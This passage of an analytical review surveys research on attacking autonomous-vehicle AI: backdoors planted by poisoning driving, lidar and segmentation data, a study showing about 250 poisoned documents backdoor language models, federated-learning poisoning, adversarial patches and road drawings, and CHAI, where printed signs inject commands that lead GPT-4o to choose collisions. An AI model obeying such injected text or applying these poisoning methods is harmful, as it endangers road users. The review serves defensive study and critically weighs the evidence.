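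They also tried random wrong labels without a trigger. With 20 per cent of the digit labels wrong, one linear model's accuracy fell from 90 to 83 per cent, a drop that a developer would probably notice. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point. The digit images are much simpler than road scenes, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about the risk to a vehicle.

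### Backdoors in driving models

A video world model predicts the next camera images from the last few. A separate action module then uses the model's internal representation of the future to plan the car's path. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacks the world model. In each poisoned clip, a delivery rider in yellow comes towards the car for four frames. The next four frames, which the model has to predict, are from the original recording, which has no rider. The model learns from these clips that such riders vanish.

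The researchers fine-tuned an open-source world model on clips from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and trained the action module on clean data only. With 5 per cent of the clips poisoned, the rider was missing from every predicted frame in 92.5 per cent of tests with the trigger. In 86.2 per cent of tests with the trigger, the rider vanished and the planned path also continued forward when the car should have slowed or given way. The clean model made both errors in 12.5 per cent of tests, so the backdoor accounts for about 74 of the 86 percentage points.

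On clips without the rider, the poisoned models scored slightly better than the clean one in both image quality and path accuracy. A developer choosing by these scores would have picked a poisoned model.

Cyclists other than the trigger also sometimes activated the backdoor. A rider in blue caused the full failure in 24.6 per cent of tests and a yellow bicycle in 31.4 per cent. These rates were far below the rate for the real trigger but about twice the clean model's rate with the yellow rider. A tester who tried many kinds of cyclist might therefore notice a problem without knowing the trigger.

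These figures warrant caution. All but one of the percentages for the full trigger are multiples of 1/80, which suggests a test set of only about 80 clips. No car followed the planned path, so the experiment does not show whether later camera images would have corrected the mistake. The attacker needs to get clips into the fine-tuning data but needs no access to the action module or the vehicle. That is plausible if the developer buys or downloads recordings, although one clip in twenty is a large share to insert unnoticed.

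In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) attacked detectors that use lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. They added a simulated reflective trigger to cars in KITTI, a public dataset, and altered the boxes that mark those cars. They then put a physical version of the trigger, disguised as an everyday car sticker, on a real vehicle and made about 500 recordings of it.

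With 15 per cent of the training data poisoned, the reported attack success rate averaged 93.5 per cent over four detectors. In this test, "success rate" means the proportion by which the detected box shrinks, not the share of attempts that worked. When the aim was to make the car disappear altogether, the rate was 95.3 per cent for VoxelNet, which uses only lidar, and 58.3 per cent for MVX-Net, which also uses an untouched camera image. The camera seems to have helped there, but it did not prevent shrinking, where MVX-Net's figure was 95.9 per cent.

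The attacker in this study releases a doctored version of a public dataset and knows nothing about the victim's model except the laser wavelength, which manufacturers publish. This attack could work against a research group that downloads its data from an unofficial source. A manufacturer that trains on its own fleet's recordings is harder to attack this way, and anyone who compares a doctored copy of KITTI with the original will find the changes.

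Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel of an image a class such as "road" or "car". Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the Pixels*, trained three segmentation networks on poisoned street scenes. Some backdoors made the networks label cars as road, while others made them label empty road as cars. Success rates ranged from 91 to 98 per cent, but they measure how much of the targeted area changes class, not whether a vehicle would make a wrong manoeuvre as a result.

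Only some of the networks kept their performance on clean data after poisoning. The usual score is the overlap between predicted and correct regions, averaged over the classes. ConvNeXt-T scored 0.63 after clean training and stayed within 0.01 of that after poisoning. PSPNet fell from 0.59 to between 0.49 and 0.51 in three of the four attacks. An ordinary acceptance test should catch a loss of 0.08 to 0.10, although Zhang and colleagues call the results comparable.

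They also built backdoors that need a second condition besides the trigger. One affects only red cars that carry the trigger, so a tester who tried the right trigger on a blue car would see nothing unusual.

This attacker can edit both images and labels in part of the training set, and uses a substitute model to prepare the trigger. A company that supplies finished datasets has this access, but a labelling contractor who returns only labels does not, because the trigger has to be in the image.

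Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, poisoned the data used in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a driving policy on recorded drives with a numerical reward at each step. The trigger was the behaviour of other cars, for example two cars passing the victim at the same time. In the poisoned recordings, the victim responded to the trigger by turning or braking suddenly, and the researchers also changed the reward.

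With 10 per cent poisoning intended to cause a sudden left turn, the policy failed to reach its destination in 56 to 100 per cent of runs with the trigger, depending on the trigger and the route's difficulty. Without the trigger it failed in 0 to 34 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 23 per cent for a clean policy. The policy steered in this test, unlike in the BadDreamer test, so the figures count failures of the whole driving task. But it received a tidy description of its surroundings from the simulator instead of raw sensor data, which removes much of what makes real driving difficult.

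At first, similar but harmless traffic, such as a single car overtaking, also triggered the backdoor and caused failures in 78 to 100 per cent of runs. Normal road testing would soon have exposed this. Chen and colleagues reduced the rate to between 0 and 13 per cent by adding recordings of similar but harmless traffic with correct driving, as many as there were poisoned recordings. The attacker therefore contributed about twice the stated 10 per cent of the dataset.

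They describe the attacker as an outside annotator with access to the full dataset, and point out that well-known driving datasets do use labelling companies. Even so, the attack requires more access than an annotator normally has. Steering commands come from the car's own log and rewards come from the developer's software, and someone who draws boxes around pedestrians doesn't need to change either.

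### A backdoor in one of many subnetworks

A supernetwork is one large set of parameters from which software can select many smaller networks, called subnetworks. A car could use a small, fast subnetwork when its processor is busy and a larger, more accurate one otherwise. The subnetworks share parameters, so the developer does not have to train and store each one separately.

*VillainNet* (ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, 2025) hides a backdoor in one chosen subnetwork. The trigger works while the car is using that subnetwork and has little effect otherwise. The paper reports a success rate of about 99 per cent and a 66-fold increase in the effort needed to check for the backdoor.

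Checking a supernetwork takes a lot of work because a clean result for one subnetwork does not show that the others are clean. A supernetwork with five adjustable parts and four settings for each contains 4⁵ = 1,024 subnetworks, so testing the ten most common covers about 1 per cent of them. To detect the attack, a test must apply the trigger to the right image and run that image through the right subnetwork.

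The 99 per cent figure applies only when the poisoned subnetwork is running. If a car used that subnetwork for 5 per cent of its driving time and the attacker could not influence the switching, a trigger met at a random moment would work about 5 per cent of the time. An attacker who could force the car to switch by overloading its processor would succeed more often.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker has to influence how the shared parameters are trained. The attacker is therefore more likely to be the supplier of the supernetwork, or an intruder in its training system, than a labelling contractor. A manufacturer can reduce the problem by allowing only a few subnetworks in the vehicle and testing each one.

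### Does the share or the number matter?

The driving experiments report poisoning as a share of the training data. For the lidar detectors, the counts in the table are that share multiplied by KITTI's 3,712 training samples.

| Experiment | Poisoned share | Approximate number | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuai and colleagues, world model and action module | 2.5% | 1,268 clips | 70.0% |
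| | 5% | 2,613 clips | 86.2% |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues, VoxelNet (shrinking) | 5% | 186 samples | 70.0% |
| | 10% | 371 samples | 90.0% |
| | 15% | 557 samples | 93.9% |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues, MVX-Net (shrinking) | 5% | 186 samples | 65% |
| | 10% | 371 samples | 69% |
| | 15% | 557 samples | 95.9% |

Attacks work better with more poisoned samples, but these results cannot show whether the number of poisoned samples or their share of the dataset is responsible. Each experiment kept the size of the dataset fixed, so both rose together. In a fleet's collection of 10 million lidar samples, 5 per cent would be 500,000 samples, which few attackers could plant. If 186 samples were enough regardless of the size of the collection, the attacker would need to poison less than 0.002 per cent of it.

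For language models, there is evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in each model, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

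In the corner-square example, adding more clean images does little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned ones, because images without the square do not affect the weights on its pixels. The same should hold for any trigger that never occurs in clean data.

The result may not carry over directly to driving, partly because driving triggers often occur in clean data. A large fleet will record many delivery riders in yellow who do not vanish, and each recording contradicts the poisoned clips. The near-miss recordings in the reinforcement learning experiment show that counterexamples can strongly change what a policy responds to. Producing gibberish is also much simpler than removing a rider from a predicted scene and planning a path through the gap.

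In the segmentation study, with "road" as the target class, the attack's success rate was 94 per cent for cars but only 1 per cent for trains. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how rarely trains appear in the dataset. Success may therefore depend on the number of poisoned examples in one class, which an overall percentage can hide.

Developers cannot safely assume that a huge driving dataset dilutes the effect of poisoned examples until someone varies the dataset's size while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed. A test report should give both the number of poisoned examples and their share of the dataset.

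### What a random check finds

Suppose a fraction p of the items in a very large dataset is poisoned and an inspector checks n items at random. The probability that the sample contains at least one poisoned item is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.01 per cent of the items are poisoned, a check of 1,000 has about a 9.5 per cent chance of including at least one. If 0.1 per cent are poisoned, the chance is about 63 per cent. At the lower rate, an inspector would have to check about 30,000 items to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. With 186 poisoned samples among 10 million, a check of 1,000 would have less than a 2 per cent chance of including one.

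By contrast, most of the driving experiments poison enough of the data that random checks would turn up many poisoned items. At a rate of 5 per cent, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 50. These experiments show that the attack works once the poisoned data are in the training set, but not that the data would pass inspection.

All these figures assume that inspectors recognise every poisoned item they see. If only one in ten looks suspicious, a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent is as hard to detect as 0.01 per cent would be for a perfect inspector, and the 63 per cent falls to 9.5 per cent. Recognition also depends on how the inspector views the data. An inspector who checks the BadDreamer clips frame by frame will see a normal street with a rider, then a normal street without one. The fault is in the transition, so the inspector has to play the clip. In the segmentation data, anyone who overlays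 the labels on the image can easily spot a car labelled as road.

Knowing where each item came from helps more than a larger random sample. Suppose again that 0.01 per cent of the dataset is poisoned, but that all the poisoned items come from one supplier who contributed 1 per cent of the data. Then 1 per cent of that supplier's items are poisoned, and a random sample of 300 of them has a 95 per cent chance of including a poisoned one. A sample drawn from the whole dataset would need 30,000 items for the same chance. A developer who samples each supplier separately does not need to suspect that supplier in advance.

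Software can examine every item, but it has a poor record of detecting poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues adapted three methods for flagging images that carry a trigger. Most of the results were close to guessing, and the best method caught 55 per cent of these images in one kind of attack. Retraining the poisoned networks on clean data, using a set one-tenth the usual size, worked better and cut the attacks' success rates from above 90 per cent to between 49 and 58 per cent. The three detection methods were designed for models that assign one label to a whole image, so detectors built for segmentation may do better.

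Chen and colleagues found similarly uneven results. Smoothing the recorded trajectories before training cut sudden-braking failures from 100 per cent to between 21 and 31 per cent, but every triggered run that ended in a sudden turn still failed. Limiting the influence of individual examples and adding noise during training, a method borrowed from differential privacy, did not change the failure rate.

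### Poisoned updates from the fleet

Federated learning rules out such checks, because the recordings stay in the vehicles. The developer has to judge from the updates alone whether someone has hijacked a vehicle or fed it false data.

Averaging the updates is the basic method, but it lets one vehicle do great damage. Suppose nine vehicles' updates would each raise a parameter by about 1 and a hijacked vehicle's update would lower it by 50. The average is (9 − 50)/10 = −4.1, so the attacker has reversed the change. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a calculation that extreme values cannot dominate, such as the median, which is still about 1 in this example. Other versions discard the highest and lowest values before averaging, or drop whole updates that lie far from the rest, as the V2X defence proposed in 2026 does.

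Such filters work well against crude attacks. A careful attacker, however, proposes 1.3 instead of −50, stays within the normal spread and repeats this small change in every training round. This approach suits backdoors because a backdoor only has to change how the model reacts to the trigger.

Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, measured how much ordinary averaging by itself dilutes an attack. They simulated a network in which 94 vehicles had data and trained a detector for attacks that flood the radio channel with messages. Each vehicle averaged its parameters with those of its neighbours over 201 rounds, without a server.

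When a vehicle trained alone, poisoning 10 per cent of its training data made it accept 94 per cent of the malicious messages that carried the trigger. In the shared system, poisoning 10 vehicles got just over 20 per cent of such messages accepted, averaged over the network. It took 70 poisoned vehicles, three quarters of the total, to reach 90 per cent. In an attack that needed no trigger, relabelling all malicious messages as harmless in the training data of 25 well-connected vehicles made the network miss more than half of the malicious messages.

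These results support the idea that sharing makes a backdoor harder to plant, but the detector was weak even without tampering, when a single vehicle's model missed about a quarter of malicious messages. The attacker also has to change training data inside each chosen vehicle. Breaking into 70 cars one by one is unrealistic, but cars of the same model run the same software, so one flaw could let an attacker into many of them at once.

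Demir and colleagues also proposed a defence that sorts the messages inside each vehicle into two groups and finds the centre of each. If a message labelled harmless lies closer to the centre of the malicious group, the vehicle removes it or changes its label before the next round. This catches relabelled attacks, but a harmless message from a car with a faulty sensor may also lie closer to the malicious centre, and the detector would then learn to treat the fault as an attack.

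Filters on the server have the same difficulty with whole vehicles. In the ten-vehicle example, eight might drive in dry cities and propose changes between 0.9 and 1.1. A ninth, which has not been tampered with, drives in snow, where the camera images look different, and proposes 3. The tenth is hijacked and proposes 1.3. A filter that rejects any change more than 1 away from the median rejects the snow vehicle's change and accepts the hijacked vehicle's. If this happens in every round, the model never learns to drive in snow, although the fleet has the data. A looser filter would accept the snow vehicle's change but also let the attacker make larger changes.

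In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in image and text models, targeting only rare inputs. They warned that defences against such backdoors can also exclude honest participants with unusual data. Vehicle developers may need those participants' recordings most, because they drive where the model is weakest.

Comparing vehicles that drive in similar conditions would help, since the vehicle driving in snow would look normal among others in snow. But the server would then need to know roughly where each vehicle drives. It would also need to see individual updates, which encryption used to prevent data leaks may hide. An attacker's vehicles can also outnumber honest ones more easily in a smaller group. A developer who uses such a filter should therefore measure how many honest updates it rejects in each region and type of weather, as well as how many attacks it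 stops.

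## Experiments that alter what a vehicle's sensors see

A model trained on untampered data can still fail on the road if its input differs from its training data. The difference may come from weather, faults or a deliberate attack. The simplest experiments edit stored images and count the model's wrong outputs. Others print the alteration and photograph it. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle acts on the model's output, which affects what its camera records next. An attack that works on stored images may fail when printed, and even a printed attack that fools the model may not change how the vehicle drives.

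### Rain, fog, darkness and failed sensors

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. They tested the detectors on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another collection, ACDC. The score was average precision, which is high when a detector finds most objects and raises few false alarms. They reported the loss as a share of the clear-weather score:

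drop = (clear score − bad-weather score) / clear score

The largest drop was 62.9 per cent, at night, which would take a score of 0.50 down to 0.19. The weakest detector, DETR, kept an average of 69 per cent of its clear-weather score across the four conditions. Scores fell most for buses and least for cars.

These figures don't predict how a car on sale would perform, because its developer would normally include night scenes in the training data. The clear-day and bad-weather scores also come from different collections, so differences in cameras and streets may explain part of the drop. The results for buses are based on test images containing only 23 buses in fog and 57 at night.

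Rain, fog and snow add noise to lidar data, block the sensor's view and cause false returns, according to *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026), which tries to separate the effect of weather from confounding factors.

Recordings of severe weather are scarce, so many benchmarks simulate it. KITTI-C, for example, applies 27 kinds of artificial corruption to camera and lidar data. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) simulates fog by degrading the images and deleting lidar points according to their distance. Its simulated snow adds false lidar points, and its simulated night changes only the camera images. Other tests black out a camera, switch off the lidar, or remove some of its beams or part of its field of view.

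Artificial fog contains only the effects its designers thought of, so *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) adds 442 recordings of real fog from northern Europe. They come from a collection in which visibility ranges from 20 to 100 metres.

Combining sensors helps when bad weather, low light or dirt impairs cameras. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which the performance of camera-only detection fell sharply in fog, snow and low light, by amounts that varied between designs. One of these studies found that dirt and raindrops on the lens also caused large losses and recommended adding lidar and radar.

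### Why weather tests do not cover attacks

Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, made much smaller but deliberately harmful changes to images. They used a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot that sends its camera images to a server. The server detects objects and lane markings, then returns speed and steering commands. Their attacker has white-box access to the object detector and can alter each image on the server before the detector processes it.

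They measured precision, the share of reported objects that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector reports. The strongest attacks changed no pixel value by more than 4 per cent of its range.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Altered in one step | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Altered in ten steps | 0.22 | 0.15 |

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the one-step method, and the ten-step method repeats it with smaller changes. The stronger attack cut recall by 78 per cent, although a person would hardly notice the changes to the images. The largest drop in the weather study, 62.9 per cent, came at night, when the whole scene looks different. The two experiments used different detectors, data and scores, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But they fit the theory that many tiny changes do great damage when they all push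 the output in the same direction.

A detector that works well in rain may still be easy to attack, because its average score on rainy images doesn't measure how it performs under the worst change an attacker could make.

Resistance to small attacks doesn't guarantee good performance in fog either. Suppose fog blends every pixel equally with a light grey of 0.8, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A black tyre then changes from 0 to 0.4, which is ten times the largest change in the Duckiebot experiment. Adversarial training limited to the changes in that experiment would not have prepared the detector for this fog.

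### From image files to a drawing on the road

An attacker who edits an image file controls every pixel, but a printed pattern has to work from different distances and angles, in changing light, and with the colours that a printer can produce. Attackers therefore search for one pattern that works on average over many random changes in size, position and angle.

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) reviews several successful experiments. A printed patch on a car's bonnet hid the car from a detector, and researchers tested camouflage on a scale model of a vehicle. Sunlight reflected from a mirror made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. Stickers have also affected commercial cars, but only road tests can show how a complete production system responds.

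*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 attacks on camera-based perception and classifies 14 of them as physical. For several of these 14, the only test environment listed is a simulator or an existing dataset, so the label "physical" does not always mean that anyone built the object used in the attack. Twenty of the 29 attacks assume white-box access, which a stranger at the roadside would not have.

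In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) tested a physical attack entirely in simulation. They designed a road-surface drawing that looks distorted from most positions but resembles a car to an approaching vehicle's camera. The attacker knows roughly how high the camera is and where vehicles will approach, but has no access to the vehicles' models. Shuvo and Hossain therefore used a transfer attack, preparing the drawing on one detector and using it against four others.

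They ran the camera tests in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. A success was a single image in which the detector confidently reported the car that wasn't there. The attack success rate exceeded 90 per cent under the best conditions, but only close to the drawing. Averages over the stretch from 9 to 3 metres away are lower:

| Test | Average success from 9 to 3 metres |
|---|---|
| Sunny or cloudy | 71% |
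| Night | 63% |
| Evening | 62% |
| Rain | 56% |
| Faster R-CNN detector | 71% |
| SSD detector | 54% |
| YOLOv5 detector | 52% |
| RetinaNet detector | 27% |

Rain weakened the attack, so bad weather is not always the hardest test of a system's security. Shuvo and Hossain attribute RetinaNet's low attack success rate to its poor detection in general. Its ordinary accuracy was 65 to 75 per cent, compared with 85 to 95 per cent for the other detectors. A developer who chose a detector by attack success rate alone would therefore have picked the one that was least accurate at detecting real objects.

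The attack probably transfers well to other detectors because the drawing is a picture of a real car. YOLOv5's internal values for the drawing and the original photograph had a correlation of about 0.97. Any detector that recognises the photograph is likely to recognise the drawing too.

At 30 miles an hour, a car covers the last 8 metres in 0.6 seconds. Shuvo and Hossain argue that having so little time forces the car to brake hard. The car has nothing in front of it to hit, so the danger would come from the vehicle behind. However, they counted camera images and gave no measurements of how hard or how often a car braked.

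A separate network simulation measured the effect on other vehicles. It assumed that a deceived car brakes and sends emergency messages ten times a second instead of once. The simulation tracked the peak age of information, which is how old the latest message has become just before a newer one arrives. With 60 vehicles it rose from 170 to 287 milliseconds, and with 120 vehicles to 321 milliseconds, which the paper gives as increases of 68 and 89 per cent.

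In the worse case, a car at 30 miles an hour would travel another 2 metres before receiving fresh information. The starting value of 170 milliseconds is puzzling, because if each car normally sends one message a second, its latest message can be up to a second old. The figure presumably pools messages from several senders. The result also depends on the simulation's assumption that cars send emergency messages because of one camera's detection. How other cars respond to a false detection they receive is a separate question.

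### When the vehicle reacts

A wrong detection in a few images may have no effect if the car combines images over time. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) therefore counted how often a simulated car stopped.

In one experiment, an attacker tries to make a car mistake pedestrians for a stop sign. Two pedestrians wear shirts that each show half of a picture of a red flower, which hides an adversarial pattern. The picture is split because a shirt is smaller than a stop sign, and the halves line up from the car's viewpoint. The attacker knows the type of camera but not the driving model, and prepares the pattern on a different detector. The pedestrians stand still in some runs and walk beside the car at its speed in others.

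In CARLA, one pedestrian never made the car stop. These are the results for two pedestrians, with ten runs in each case:

| Picture on the shirts | Stops, standing still | Stops, walking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Flower only | 0 | 3 |
| Flower with hidden pattern | 0 | 5 |

The comparison between standing and walking is the most convincing. According to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, a gap as large as 5 to 0 would arise about 3 per cent of the time if movement made no difference. Walking keeps the picture in view for longer, so the car slows repeatedly before it reaches the junction.

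The evidence that the hidden pattern matters is much weaker. A gap as large as 5 to 3 would arise by chance about 65 per cent of the time, and one as large as 5 to 1 about 14 per cent of the time. The driving model reported more stop signs per pedestrian with the plain flower than with the pattern. On stored images, the success rate against the detector used to prepare the pattern was 33 per cent with it and under 1 per cent without it, but this large advantage could not be confirmed in the driving test.

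The conditions also favoured the attack. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues chose the driving model because it was the only one of the 27 available that obeyed stop signs properly. They tested it at a junction from which they had removed a real stop sign, and it detected stop signs there even when no pedestrians were present. The simulator matched the pedestrians' speed to the car's exactly, which real people would find difficult.

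In Al Islam and El-Wakeel's closed-loop test, the Duckiebot drove around a track with three stop signs while an attacker delayed or dropped data on the link between the robot and the server. The attacker did not alter the images and needed no knowledge of the models.

| Network condition | Stop signs obeyed, out of three |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3 |
| 100 ms delay | 3 |
| 150 ms delay | 0 |
| 250 ms delay | 0 |
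| 0.5% of data packets lost | 2 |
| 2% lost | 1 |
| 5% lost | 1 |

These values come from the paper's table. In its text, the decline is more gradual and the robot obeyed all three signs at 0.5 per cent loss. Either way, a modest delay made a robot with working perception break the rules. The threshold between 100 and 150 milliseconds applies to this robot and its controller. A car that makes its driving decisions on board would not depend on the link in this way.

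Al Islam and El-Wakeel conclude that altered images and network delays would worsen each other's effects, but they report no run that combined the two. The white-box attack also assumes that the attacker can already edit images on the server. That attacker might find it easier to change the steering commands.

### Printed text taken as an instruction

Vision-language models process images and text together, so they can read signs in a scene. This helps at roadworks, where a worker may hold up a handwritten board, but it also exposes the vehicle to prompt injection. In this attack, text that a model should treat as information changes its behaviour as if it were an instruction from the operator. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed such text in front of a vehicle's cameras.

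The attack is black-box: the attacker can query the model and knows its task and its developer's standing instructions, but not its parameters. A second language model generates short commands and revises them based on the results. A search program then looks for the combination of command and colours that works best across several images.

The driving tests used DriveLM, a method in which a vision-language model answers a series of questions about images from six cameras and then a question about what the vehicle should do. The images were still photographs from nuScenes, chosen because a wrong action in those scenes could cause a collision. The tests covered GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5 8B, an open model small enough to run on a local computer.

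The reported success rate of 81.8 per cent is for attacks on GPT-4o, tested on the same photographs used to design the signs. The rate for InternVL was 54.7 per cent. In *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), UC Santa Cruz described the 81.8 per cent as success "on driverless cars", although no car was driving in that test. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer on new photographs and in a later test with a small robotic car.

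| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New driving photographs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot, sign beside the path | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

On the new photographs, the sign raised GPT-4o's rate of dangerous answers by about 80 percentage points but InternVL's by only 18, because InternVL often gave the dangerous answer without the sign. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability on new images to its better reading of text, so improving a model's ability to read can make this attack easier.

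A sign's colours considerably affected whether its command worked. In one scene, GPT-4o stopped for pedestrians despite a sign reading "Proceed", but proceeded when the researchers changed only the sign's colours. In a larger test with the same goal, well-chosen commands in plain colours succeeded 66 per cent of the time, and randomly chosen commands in optimised colours succeeded 58 per cent of the time. Optimising both the command and the colours raised the rate to 84 per cent.

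Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked. In these examples, the model selected a left turn across a crossing where people were walking. Burbano and colleagues give no success rates by language, but the examples suggest that an attacker could use a sign that most passers-by cannot read.

The robotic car drove in a university corridor where a second robot blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o read the printed sign and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but still took the sign to mean that it was safe to proceed. The percentages come from photographs taken from the robot's position in different lighting, so they measure wrong commands rather than crashes. For the comparison without an attack, the researchers removed the sign, so the test doesn't show how the model would have responded to a sign with harmless text.

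The study's only closed-loop test with a reported success rate used a simulated drone that had to choose a roof to land on. The drone always chose the safe roof when the sign was absent, but chose the unsafe one in 92 per cent of runs when the sign was present. On still images of a similar task, the attack's success rate was 73 per cent. A closed loop does not always weaken an attack, and a sign that stays readable throughout the approach has many chances to work.

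They also added artificial rain to drone images that already contained the sign. In a task to find a police car, GPT-4o's error rate fell from 91 to 80 per cent, while InternVL's rose from 67 to 77 per cent. They did not test rain without the sign, so the weather may have caused some of InternVL's extra errors.

Burbano and colleagues tested CHAI on general-purpose models, leaving models specially trained for driving to future work, and tested no production car. In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, Ismail (2026) asked the industry how far the results apply to vehicles now on the road. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems, said the attack would matter only if a car relied solely on such a model for sensing and control. An unnamed source at a self-driving company said no production car yet did so. Neither supplied test results, and Mobileye has a commercial interest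 in the answer. The 81.8 per cent figure therefore does not estimate the risk in cars now sold, but it is a warning to developers who plan to give these models control.

### What defences could gain and what they cost

None of the four attack studies tested a defence against its own attack, so they do not show how much robust training, input filters or additional sensors would help, or how well such defences would withstand adaptive attacks. The defences they propose can still be compared by what they would require and which attacks they would miss.

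On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, adversarial training made models much harder to fool but less accurate on unaltered images. Shuvo and Hossain doubt that it could cover every shape and viewing angle of a road drawing.

Another form of robust training prepares a model for missing sensors. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* describes training a model with both camera and lidar data half of the time, only camera data a quarter of the time, and only lidar data a quarter of the time, so that it can learn to work when either sensor is missing. This training does not prepare the model for an attack in which a working camera captures a sharp image of a false object.

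Input filters are meant to clean or reject data before the model uses it. A program could remove all text from camera images to prevent attacks like CHAI, but it would also remove the text on road signs and on the boards that workers hold up at roadworks. Accepting text only from authenticated senders might suit a household robot, but Burbano and colleagues argue that it would fail on public streets, where a vehicle may have to follow a stranger's directions.

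Filters also add delay. In the Duckiebot experiment, the robot obeyed every stop sign with a delay of 100 milliseconds, but would have obeyed none if a filter had added another 50. Waiting for several images also delays the reaction. A car at 30 miles an hour takes 0.37 seconds to go from 8 metres to 3 metres from the road drawing, and a camera running at 30 images a second records about 11 images as it does. Requiring ten detections in a row might block some of these false alarms, but it would also delay the reaction to a real pedestrian by a third of a second, during which the car would travel 4.5 metres.

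Combining camera, lidar and radar is the most promising defence against a flat drawing, because lidar and radar measure distance directly. Suppose a car accepts an object only when at least two of the three sensors report it. If the drawing always fools the camera, and the lidar and radar each report a false object 2 per cent of the time, the drawing succeeds in 1 − 0.98², or about 4 per cent, of cases. If snow raises the lidar's false reports to 20 per cent, the drawing's success rate rises to 1 − 0.98 × 0.8, or about 22 per cent.

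The vote can also reject real objects. Suppose the camera detects 95 per cent of pedestrians and the other two sensors detect 80 per cent each, with independent errors. The car then accepts 94.4 per cent of pedestrians if at least two sensors must agree, compared with 99.8 per cent if one sensor is enough. These figures are invented, but a developer can do the same calculation with measured ones. It has to count missed pedestrians as well as false alarms, because the stricter rule will always look better on false alarms alone.

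The calculation also assumes that an attack affects only one sensor. Gupta and Passerone describe an adaptive attack that keeps false lidar data consistent with the camera image. The attack was tested on three lidar-only detectors and five models that combine lidar with a camera. In the lidar poisoning experiment, too, an untouched camera gave only partial protection.

Extra sensors help less against printed commands. Lidar and radar cannot read signs, so they provide no evidence against one that orders a left turn. They can detect people on a crossing, but in Burbano and colleagues' example GPT-4o had already recognised the people and still selected the turn. The system lacked a separate check that could block any manoeuvre into an occupied path, regardless of the model's stated reason. Ismail describes a similar Mobileye design, in which one component evaluates the proposed route and can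 reject it in favour of another. Such a check should prevent the turn into the crossing, but unless it also uses a map, a false sign could still send the car the wrong way down an empty one-way street.

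## Experiments with false data from other vehicles and networks

An attacker can also deceive a car by sending it false data over V2X, without putting anything in front of its sensors. Digital signatures give only partial protection, because they do not show whether a message's content is true. The sending vehicle signs each message with a secret key, and the receiver uses a certificate to confirm that a registered vehicle sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) points out that an attacker who has hijacked a registered car fabricates the data inside it, so authentication on the radio link does not prevent this.

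In an early study, *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (2018), Chen, Yin and colleagues examined a traffic light controller, sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, that timed green lights using the positions and speeds that cars broadcast. Because many cars had no radio, the controller estimated the length of a queue from the last radio-equipped car stopped in it. A single car that falsely reported being stopped far back could therefore make the controller detect a long queue that did not exist. In simulation, such false reports could make traffic move less efficiently than it would without the connected system.

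### What the receiver can check

Cars can share perception data in three forms, which differ in how much evidence reaches the receiver.

In early fusion, vehicles send raw sensor data, usually lidar points. The receiver runs its own detector on all the points and can test whether they are physically possible. For example, a laser beam cannot return points from behind a solid wall. However, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* that attackers can fabricate points that obey such constraints. Neither of these two studies tests early fusion, because raw data needs so much radio capacity.

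In intermediate fusion, each car processes its sensor data with the first part of a neural network and sends the resulting learned features, a grid of numbers that describes its surroundings. The receiver merges the grids, and the rest of the network converts them into detections. Nobody can identify an object such as a cyclist directly from the numbers, so the receiver can only check a grid by measuring how much it differs from the others, or by comparing its detections with and without the shared data. Most research uses intermediate fusion because it needs less bandwidth than sharing raw data and preserves more information than sharing finished detections.

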